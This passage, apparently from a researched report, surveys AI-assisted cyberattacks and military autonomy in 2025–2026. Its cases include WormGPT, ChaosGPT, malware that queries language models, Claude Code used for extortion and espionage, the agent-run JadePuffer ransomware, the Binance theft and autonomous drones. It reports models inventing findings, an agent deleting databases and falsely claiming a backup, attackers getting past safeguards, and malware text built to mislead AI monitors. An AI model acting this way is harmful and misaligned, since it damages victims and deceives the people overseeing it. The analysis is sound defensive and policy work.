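When the experts answered the survey, AI models were already good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. That changed with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in early 2026. Anthropic tested it on a set of web browser flaws, and it produced working exploits 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced only two in hundreds of tries on the same flaws.

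Halstead and Righetti still did not think AI had reached the level they described. Expert teams with large computing budgets had produced the exploits Anthropic reported, and none of these combined all the features of an elite exploit. Anthropic had also not released Mythos to the public without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that an open-weight version without safeguards would reach that level. Whether AI has reached it depends on what ordinary hackers can use, so a company's decision about access can matter as much as the model's ability.

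### Disagreement about release

The survey compared unrestricted open-weight release with two alternatives. Under one, the company keeps the model on its own computers and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Under the other, selected defenders get four months of unrestricted access before everyone else can download the model. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both alternatives would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but individual answers varied widely, and some expected little effect.

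Respondents thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers. A more capable group might get around the refusals or steal the model, then sell exploits to others. Refusals can also hinder honest security researchers, whose requests often look much like an attacker's.

Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of common software now install a patch within two weeks to three months of its release. If installation took three months, defenders would have only about a month to find the flaws and write the patches. Some respondents also objected that attackers could keep using the model after its release to look for flaws the defenders had missed.

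The best policy therefore depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which may change over time. The researchers expect attackers to benefit first, because AI can help people write exploits and patches faster but has less effect on how quickly they install the patches. Later, developers could use the same models to remove flaws from new software before releasing it. Delaying attackers' access would be most useful during the first period, but only if defenders can fix their systems before that period ends.

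## AI-driven malware and attacks found in use

Attacks found in use are hard to interpret because investigators usually see only some code or the activity of one account, and have to infer who was behind it and how much of the work a person did. Several cases that looked like AI acting alone involved a lot of human work, and one that looked like crime turned out to be university research.

### Chatbots made or sold for harm

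In April 2023 an anonymous user gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 a list of goals that included destroying humanity and becoming immortal. The user called the agent ChaosGPT and posted a video of it running. It searched the web for powerful weapons, wrote menacing posts on Twitter and tried to recruit another AI model, which refused. The agent harmed nobody, and Twitter later suspended its account.

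ChaosGPT is a real example of what Pistono and Yampolskiy called "just add your own goals". The user added the goals in a few lines of text, which gave the agent no new abilities. The user may well have meant it as a joke, in which case it wasn't malevolent AI in the strict sense. Its failure is weak evidence about agents in 2026, because agents in early 2023 tended to lose track of any task with more than a few steps.

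In July 2023 the security company SlashNext reported that someone was selling access to WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards, on a hacking forum. Despite its name, WormGPT was not a computer worm. The seller said it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, with extra training on material about malware. SlashNext had it write an email in which a fake chief executive pressed an employee to pay an invoice, and found the result persuasive. The seller closed the service that August after it drew heavy publicity.

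Others soon reused the WormGPT name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer services with that name and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. Trend Micro, another security company, had concluded in 2024 that most criminal chatbots were ordinary commercial models with a new interface. The evidence suggests that WormGPT's successors were mostly repackaged versions of existing models. The original may have involved some real training, but the main source for that claim is its seller.

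A repackaged model can still help a criminal, so whether a chatbot is repackaged matters more to the people trying to stop it. xAI can cut off a service that secretly runs on Grok, but Mistral can't do the same with Mixtral, because anyone can download that model and run it themselves. None of these reports establishes how many victims the chatbots' customers had, and criminals who sell to other criminals have an incentive to exaggerate.

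### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Malware written with a chatbot is an ordinary program, but some newer malware sends requests to a language model after reaching the victim's computer and uses the answers to determine its next actions or produce new code. Google described five families of AI-related malware in November 2025.

| Family | Connection with AI | Status, according to Google |
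|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | A model wrote commands for collecting files and information | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | It used AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for login details | Used in attacks |
| FRUITSHELL | It contained text meant to mislead AI-based security software | Used in attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | It was designed to have Google's Gemini rewrite its code to avoid detection | Experimental |
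| PROMPTLOCK | A model wrote the ransomware's code as it ran | Experimental |

The malware PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG, has the best evidence of real use. Ukraine's computer emergency team found it in July 2025 in emails to Ukrainian government bodies. The team attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. Google later called it the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation. The model contributed little, because it wrote short commands for collecting documents and information about the computer that the malware's author could have written in advance.

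PROMPTFLUX had a more ambitious design but was less finished. Its author had disabled the part meant to replace the program's own code, and Google said the version it examined could not compromise a victim's device or network. FRUITSHELL didn't call a model. The five families are evidence that attackers were experimenting, but only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT had used a model on real victims' computers.

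In August 2025 the security company ESET found samples of PromptLock on a public malware-scanning site and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET said it had seen no attacks and that the program seemed to be a prototype, but much of the press treated it as the work of criminals. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had written the program for a study and uploaded it to the site during testing. In their experiments, it correctly identified between 63% and 96% of the sensitive files on a computer, depending on the type of machine.

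ESET had been right about what the code did. But Yampolskiy's 2012 definition of hazardous software requires a malicious purpose, which nobody can establish from code alone. If a criminal had written the same program, it would have been hazardous intelligent software, or something close to it.

A company can block requests from malware that depends on its model. CLOSEDQUORUM, which researchers found in 2026, partly avoids this problem. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that the malware queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action, and can continue if it loses access to one of them. Two of the four companies behind these models are Chinese, one is French and one is American, so cutting the malware off completely could require cooperation between companies that rarely work together.

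### Anthropic's two reports of 2025

An agent can carry out much more of an attack. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Under the criminal's direction, the agent helped break into networks, chose which files to take, studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic closed the accounts but did not publicly identify the criminal.

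That November, Anthropic described a larger operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. According to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, Claude Code handled 80–90% of the operation, from studying the targets to stealing their data, and people stepped in at a few decision points.

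The percentage is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the hands-on work the agent did, not how important that work was. If a person chooses a victim and a program then tries a thousand passwords, the program has done nearly all the work by count, but the person decided who got hurt. People chose GTG-1002's targets and built the system that divided the attack into tasks for Claude. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes overstated or invented findings, such as claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

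Some security researchers doubted the account and complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that defenders normally use to confirm an attack and look for it on their own networks. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also corrected its announcement. It had first written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

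Doubts about the attribution are reasonable because Anthropic asked readers to trust evidence they couldn't see. The company is less likely to have invented the agent's role. It had the complete record of what its model did, and although the report was useful to the company, it was also embarrassing because the attackers had got past its safeguards. Later cases also make that level of automation more plausible. Happe and colleagues mention an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance in which someone used a freely available agent program to hack autonomously.

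AI can also do one difficult part of an attack that people otherwise run. The Hacker News reports that in May 2026 Google identified, with high confidence, the first zero-day exploit that someone had developed with AI's help. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw for which no patch exists yet.)

### JadePuffer

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig went further than Anthropic when it reported an extortion attack that a language model had run from end to end. Michael Clark (2026), Sysdig's director of threat research, describes the attack in detail in *JADEPUFFER*. (Clark has no connection to the *Import AI* newsletter.) Sysdig calls the unknown operator JadePuffer.

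The agent broke into an internet-facing server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and other secrets, and used it to attack a separate company database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note, then began deleting whole databases. It produced more than 600 separate pieces of code during the attack.

Clark lists four lines of evidence that a model was in charge:

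1. The code was full of comments explaining why each step was worthwhile, even in fragments meant to run once. People rarely bother to write these, but language models do so by habit.
2. The agent diagnosed its own failures quickly. After one failed login, it sent a corrected 15-line program within 31 seconds.
3. It responded to ordinary written text on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.
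4. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a well-known example from technical documentation, which a model could have memorised in training.

The speed of the corrections is probably the best evidence. A person with a prepared script could react just as fast, but only to problems they had foreseen, and these corrections matched the particular errors. The Bitcoin address is much weaker evidence. It belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and Clark can't tell whether the model made the address up or the operator supplied it. He calls this an unresolved question, which leaves three clearer lines of evidence.

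The attack did real damage, but it was badly executed as extortion. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. If the model invented the Bitcoin address, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The agent wrote in its code that it had copied the data elsewhere before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

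According to IT Pro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Clark clarified that a person set up the infrastructure, found the initial login details and chose the victim. Happe and colleagues therefore overstate the AI's role when they describe the operation as "performed entirely by an LLM" (a large language model). The database login gave the agent full administrative control, which is a large head start. Clark originally said only that nobody knew where the login details came from.

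This also weakens Clark's conclusion that running ransomware now takes no more skill than running an agent. The operator may have been a novice, but nobody outside the operation knows who they were, which model they used or what they told it to do. The targets were neglected systems with flaws, some of them years old, so the case doesn't show that an agent could do the same to a well-defended company.

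Sysdig sells security software and has a commercial interest in new threats, but unlike Anthropic, it published much of the evidence, so other specialists could judge it. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that the same attacker later used a second ransomware program, ENCFORGE, against the same environment. Sysdig describes ENCFORGE as built to destroy AI models.

### The victim's own AI tool

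On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The AI involved belonged to Binance, although some coverage presented the theft as an AI attack.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports the company's account of the attack. In June an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, posing as a fake company. After several interviews, they sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they used stolen login details to start emptying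 the exchange's wallets.

The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) describes the AI tool as a springboard. That description doesn't make clear whether the tool made any decisions or only had access that the attackers wanted. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, went through the other steps and said, "None of it required a model." He thought the tool was the only new element.

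Segal is probably right about those steps, since criminals used fake recruiters and tampered software long before language models. His point also shows a limit to account bans, because the tool's legitimate user here was a Binance employee. A company that gives an AI tool access to its systems has to restrict what the tool can reach, as it would for an employee.

The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it had already linked to other cryptocurrency thefts. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation a "grave political provocation". Binance promised to cover customers' losses. Its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, estimated that about $3 billion had been frozen. Constantin puts the amount frozen or intercepted by 3 November at $2.85 billion.

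AI systems can harm real organisations even without an attacker. In 2026, Anthropic and others disclosed that models under test had entered outside companies' systems, though nobody had designed the models to do harm.

### Has an AI-driven worm appeared in the wild?

By early December 2026, no worm outside a laboratory had been publicly confirmed to use a language model to work out how to enter new computers. PROMPTSTEAL used a model but did not spread by itself. GTG-1002's agents and JadePuffer moved between machines within an attack, but nobody reported that they installed copies of themselves and went on to new victims unaided.

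Shai-Hulud, an ordinary worm that appeared in September 2025, infected packages on npm, a public library of code that programmers build into their own software. It stole programmers' login details and used them to infect other packages, reaching more than 500 in the first outbreak. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the security company Aikido found the worm's code again in four package releases in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days.

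Palo Alto Networks, another security company, judged with moderate confidence that a language model had helped write part of the original Shai-Hulud, partly because the code contained emojis and unusually chatty comments. Even if it did, the finished worm followed fixed instructions, unlike the Toronto laboratory worm, which a model directed.

Malware that looks like an AI agent doesn't necessarily contain or use one, though headlines can blur this distinction. Antipov (2026), in *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента* ("An attack that looks like an AI agent's ordinary work"), reports on another npm worm, found by the security company CrowdStrike, that can destroy files on programmers' systems. Looking like an AI agent may help malware escape notice on a computer where real agents are running.

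The nearest candidate for an AI-driven worm came in October 2026. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looks for unprotected language models to hijack and recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency for its operator. The agent itself searches for new machines and takes over AI systems it finds there, which goes further than a model writing code in advance. It would be a worm if the captured systems then searched for and captured others without help. If the original agent does all the recruiting, it is closer to a botnet with an automated recruiter.

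The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence that no large AI-driven outbreak has happened. An AI-driven worm would have to send many requests to a model or move very large files, and security companies are eager to announce the first case. It is weaker evidence about small outbreaks, which could die out before anyone worked out that an AI was directing them. Attackers may also have had little reason to try, since Shai-Hulud spread widely with fixed instructions and JadePuffer did its damage without spreading from victim to victim.

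Jamieson O'Reilly, who had criticised Palisade's tests for using easy targets, made a similar criticism of the Toronto experiment. But he told Fortune that he had "no doubt that AI-driven propagation is a real and growing capability".

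## Misuse records kept by AI companies and governments

A single attack, however well documented, can't show how common such attacks are. AI companies and government agencies see far more cases. The companies' records describe customers who broke the rules, while the governments' mostly describe victims. By late 2026 both sets of records suggested that AI-assisted hacking was increasing, but neither showed by how much.

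### The 832 banned accounts

The most detailed public study is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated monitoring and its own investigations. They are only some of the accounts it banned that year. The researchers chose them because their records were detailed enough to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques.

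The researchers summarised what each account had done and picked out the techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

| What people used the model for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 84% |
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Moving deeper into a victim's network | 6.5% |

*One account can appear in several rows.*

Most people used the model to prepare attacks, and few used it to move around a network they had already entered. Skill made little difference to the range of their requests. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled asked for help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20. These figures don't show whether they carried out any of the techniques successfully.

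Guru and colleagues also treat each account as a separate "actor", but one person can open several accounts, so the number of people may be well below 832.

### The rise from 33% to 56%

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on what they knew about the person, how much the model contributed, and the damage the activity did or could have done.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so a zero for any component makes the whole score zero. Anthropic's formula adds them. If an account rates 0.9 for the person, 0.9 for the model's help and 0 for damage, multiplying gives zero, but adding with equal weights gives 60% of the maximum. This keeps working malware on the list even when nobody has found a victim. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack will succeed. An inexperienced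 user with no harmful purpose who accidentally produced a working exploit could score fairly high.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. With this many accounts, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI more for work inside victims' networks. Some of their other figures support this. Use of the model to look for accounts on a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. But these changes are small compared with the jump in risk ratings. The most common techniques hardly changed, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The researchers accept that the ratings may have risen partly because investigators could see more of what people were doing.

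The scoring also gives extra weight to activity inside a network. This probably explains part of why accounts that used the model to move through a network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. A selected group of accounts can't show that, because its size depends on how many records were detailed enough to include.

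### How better detection can look like more misuse

Suppose ten people misuse a model in each half of a year. Each time, six use it only to write malware, and the other four also use it inside a victim's network, which the company rates as higher risk. The company's monitoring recognises malware fairly well but misses most activity inside networks until the company fixes that weakness halfway through the year.

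| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| People misusing the model | 10 | 10 |
| Lower-risk cases the company catches | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Higher-risk cases the company catches | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Total cases on record | 5 | 8 |
| Higher-risk share of recorded cases | 20% | 50% |

The company's records show 60% more misuse and a much larger share of dangerous users, though neither has changed.

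Records can also make misuse look less serious than it is. If the four higher-risk users switched to an open-weight model, the company would record four cases, all of them lower risk. Its figures would look excellent even though all ten people were still misusing AI.

A company could reduce the first error by running its newest detection software on stored records from both periods. Guru and colleagues don't describe such a check. Comparisons with later years will be even harder, because Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring to cover the high-risk behaviour the study identified.

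### What companies choose to publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish periodic threat reports, which mostly describe individual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Those involved included suspected state-sponsored hackers, criminals, spyware sellers, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Their projects ranged from fake dating apps that defrauded users to systems for monitoring dissidents.

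In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attacks, while people chose the targets and reviewed what had been stolen. Most of the 832 accounts, by contrast, used AI for preparation. The later dates may explain part of the difference, but Anthropic also picked the September cases because they were notable and new. It says they aren't typical, so they can't show what most misuse looks like.

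A company's own interests also affect what it counts as misuse. The September report covers unauthorised distillation at length. In this practice, a competitor secretly collects a model's answers to train its own model. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of this and attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Distillation directly threatens Anthropic's business. It could matter to the public too, since Anthropic argues that the copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. But if these exchanges were added to a count of misuse, they would far outnumber everything else in it.

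Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credits their safeguards with greatly limiting such use. The safeguards may well have worked, but attackers who expected them to work may also have gone elsewhere, where Anthropic couldn't see the harm they caused.

### Misuse outside a company's view

A company normally sees only what people do with its own models, and many operations use models from several companies. The fake dating apps, for example, used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for the remaining work. If each company published its part as a separate case, a reader who added up the reports would count one operation several times.

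When an attacker uses stolen access, the activity appears in the records under an honest customer's name until somebody notices. In one case that Anthropic describes, an attacker used a victim's access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Anthropic says the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, which gave Anthropic a record of requests it would not otherwise have seen. One came from a person Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who asked whether someone on surveillance footage was behaving abnormally. The person believed Moonshot's model was doing the analysis.

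Nobody has comparable records of misuse for open-weight models running on private computers. This gap will probably matter more as such models improve, because people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to use them.

Public incident databases can't fill the gap left by company and government records, since they depend heavily on the press. Press attention can also distort their counts over time, because journalists are more likely to ask whether AI was behind an attack soon after a famous AI-driven one.

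### The official warnings of autumn 2026

Government agencies learn about attacks from victims, whatever model the attacker used. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The NCSC blamed freely available programs that use AI agents to break into computer systems. Their makers intended them for testing defences, but attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

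The NCSC's warning links the attacks to AI fairly firmly, because organisations had reported incidents involving these programs. The agency did not quantify the rise, although it had a baseline. Earlier in the year it was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had held fairly steady since October 2025, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

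Three weeks before the November notice, the NCSC's annual report warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks to come. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI was helping people find many more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Both statements could be true, because if attackers hand work to AI that they used to do themselves, AI-assisted attacks will increase even when the total number of attacks does not.

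Japan has much better data, but its link to AI is weaker. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (2026), counts reports of personal data leaks caused by unauthorised access. It received 166 in April, 303 in September (about 10 a day) and 830 in the first 16 days of October (52 a day). Businesses reported 1,256 such incidents in the entire previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

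Japanese businesses must report these leaks whether or not AI played a part, so the surge can't come from people getting better at recognising AI. But some of it may come from double counting, since a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same event. One break-in at a contractor with 50 clients could produce 51 reports. The October figures are also preliminary and leave out most of the finance and telecoms industries.

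The regulator's public figures don't cover AI use, so they can't show how many of the 830 reports involved it. The connection to AI comes from news coverage such as *Double Trouble* (2026), a Nippon.com article that describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools". The timing is consistent with that description.

The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) draws on FBI investigations and victims' reports. It lists signs of AI use, including very fast decisions and quick corrections after failed attempts, which are similar to the evidence in the JadePuffer case. It uses the term "super intelligence" only because an executive order requires that term for AI, as Skinner explains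 in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The software is far from a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it has responded to "numerous incidents" involving these attack programs. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026). The FBI gave no count either.

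One of the programs appeared in July and was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 installations visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these belong to researchers and professional testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers, but it is good evidence that removing the program from one website did not stop its spread.

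A real rise in AI-assisted attacks seems likely, though its size is unknown. Otto reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (2026) that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, and a change in one country's reporting habits wouldn't explain alerts from several countries. But the alerts aren't fully independent, because agencies read one another's. Once an alert describes the signs of an AI tool, victims can look for those signs in their own records, and some attacks that would have passed as ordinary are then classified as AI-assisted.

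### Are these attacks new?

Early company reports found that AI made attackers faster but gave them few new abilities. Google reported this in January 2025 about hackers using its Gemini models. That October, OpenAI reported that attackers were adding AI to methods they already had.

Most officials still said much the same in late 2026. CISA says the attack programs change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the flaws they exploit. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses involved and said a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents were using. *AI Security 2026* (2026), based on the security company Sophos' own casework, is slightly more cautious and describes evidence of entirely new kinds of attack as "limited rather than absent".

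Guru and colleagues think this approach misses agents that link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. Every technique they observed was in the standard catalogue, but the catalogue has no entry for such an agent. The group behind the largely automated operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that were rated low risk. A list of individual techniques doesn't show new ways of combining them, so familiar techniques are only weak evidence that the attacks were familiar too.

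The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "new" refers only to methods or also to scale. Attackers who use AI to do far more at once may still rely on familiar methods, but the scale creates a different problem for the people they target.

Some cases from 2026 go beyond doing the same work faster. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products could recognise its malware. When one could, the agents changed the malware and tested it again until it escaped detection. Hackers have long done this by hand, but the speed affects how useful detection is. Once a security company identifies a piece of malware, its customers are protected only until the attackers replace it, so they get much less protection if that takes an hour rather than a week.

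The 2026 cases are consistent with the finding that attackers mostly use familiar techniques, but that finding is less reassuring than it was in 2025, because defences that depend on attackers being slow will lose much of their value. Removing the underlying weakness still works however fast the attacker is, and the NCSC says that standard security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. Current attack programs also generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, which helps defenders find them, though the agency warns that future versions may be harder to detect.

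## Military use: sabotage software and autonomous weapons

Militaries order software and weapons specifically to do damage, while criminals mostly misuse AI built for other purposes, so military use is the obvious place to look for AI designed for harm. Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy listed robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons as the main kinds of AI made dangerous on purpose. All of these now exist in some form, but the best-documented cyber weapons contained no modern AI, and the armed ground robots in Ukraine have mostly been remote-controlled. Drones come closest to what he described, though the public evidence that any have chosen their own targets is thin.

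### Stuxnet and fast16

Stuxnet was a worm that the United States and Israel created to damage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Neither government has officially admitted this. A Dutch mole installed it in Iran in the autumn of 2007, according to the journalist Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The worm did its damage gradually and went undetected for three years. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the enrichment plant.

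The program fast16 is slightly older, but its purpose became public only in 2026. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne found a copy in 2019 and spent years failing to decipher it. He and a colleague then used AI to work out that it falsified the results of very precise calculations. *Fast16*, a report by the security company Symantec, confirms that the program tampered with simulations of explosions, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research. Engineers would have seen successful tests as failures and wasted time on a problem that didn't exist.

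The evidence about who made fast16 is indirect. Its name appears in one of the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked, which suggests the NSA or an ally wrote it. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "probably US in origin" in *Fast16 Malware* (2026). The physicist David Albright, who heads the institute that studied the centrifuges, is confident the target was Iran but can't exclude North Korea or Syria. Nobody has shown how much delay it caused, or whether its victims ever noticed it.

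As Schneier's post says, fast16 came out years before Stuxnet. But Zero Day describes evidence that people were developing both in 2005, so they may have been parts of one campaign. The post also quotes a warning that fast16 could cause "catastrophic damage to real-world equipment", but Albright highly doubts that its false results would have reached a real device, because the engineers would have seen that their tests kept failing.

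Both programs seem to have been meant only to slow Iran down until it returned to negotiations. Pistono and Yampolskiy expected a malevolent AI to avoid open force for fear of alerting people, and these programs depended on secrecy for much the same reason. But even very capable makers didn't keep complete control. People discovered Stuxnet because it spread beyond its target and crashed other computers.

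Neither program needed AI because its makers already knew so much about the target. Symantec's Vikram Thakur called the expertise and human effort behind fast16 "massive". Fast16's developers apparently kept finding out which versions of the simulation software the engineers were using. An AI system might now do much of the programming, but it couldn't replace a spy inside the plant. AI would help more when attackers don't know what they will find, as with the Toronto laboratory worm.

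In Yampolskiy's terms, Stuxnet and fast16 were therefore hazardous software but not hazardous intelligent software. Jack Clark suggests in *Import AI 457* that a superintelligence might use similar sabotage to stop anyone from building a rival. The case shows that sabotage of research can stay hidden for a long time, but it isn't evidence that an AI would attempt it.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

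The US Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention ..." The Pentagon adopted almost the same wording in 2012, three years before Yampolskiy's paper, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It emphasises that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. The person who activated it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

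Neither definition requires AI. The ICRC regards mines as crude autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive excludes them. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, so it would not cover Stuxnet, however independently the software acted. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s.

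News reports often use "AI weapon" for systems that leave very different decisions to people.

| What the software does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends targets | Decides whether to attack each one | Israeli intelligence systems in Gaza |
| Guides the weapon in the last seconds of flight | Chooses the target beforehand | Switchblade 600, an American drone |
| Selects and attacks targets unaided | Activates the weapon | Harpy; reportedly Russia's V2U drone |

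Only the systems in the last row are autonomous weapons under either definition. Some of these have a human "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can intervene. A human is "in the loop" when the system needs a person's approval to act.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is hard to apply because the Pentagon counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones search the area and attack whatever tanks they find, it is unclear whether a person still chose the targets, or whether the commander is responsible if the drones break the law.

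### Libya and Ukraine

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces on the government's side in Libya had used drones, including the Kargu-2 from the Turkish company STM, against retreating troops and supply convoys in 2020. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that it could attack without a data connection to its operator. Some news reports concluded that this was the first time a robot had attacked people on its own.

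The panel's account describes how the weapons were set up, but it gives no evidence that a particular drone chose its own target and doesn't say that one killed anybody. The missing data connection doesn't prove autonomy either, because a drone can finish an attack without a link if its operator picked the target before the link failed. STM disputes that the weapon was autonomous and says an operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes. The company's denial isn't decisive, because defence companies, according to Just Security, tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

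AI has been added to drones in Ukraine mainly because jamming often cuts the radio link as a drone approaches its target. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that drones able to finish the flight alone hit their targets about 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for those under manual control. At those rates, even with a person still choosing the target, an attacker needs fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

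Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used similar technology in June 2025 to attack airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could adjust their course after losing contact and use onboard cameras to identify and prioritise targets. But operators had chosen the final groups of targets on their screens, so the attack was probably semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, is a better candidate for an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian intelligence reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine is Russia's enemy, but its specialists have published details of the drone's components, so they apparently had examples to study. Components can show that a drone has enough computing power to recognise targets, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it has chosen one without help. In July 2026, Just Security was still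 writing that the V2U could "reportedly" choose targets itself.

### Target recommendations in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham of an Israeli system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. According to some of them, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

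The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently that each target was allowed under international law and Israeli rules.

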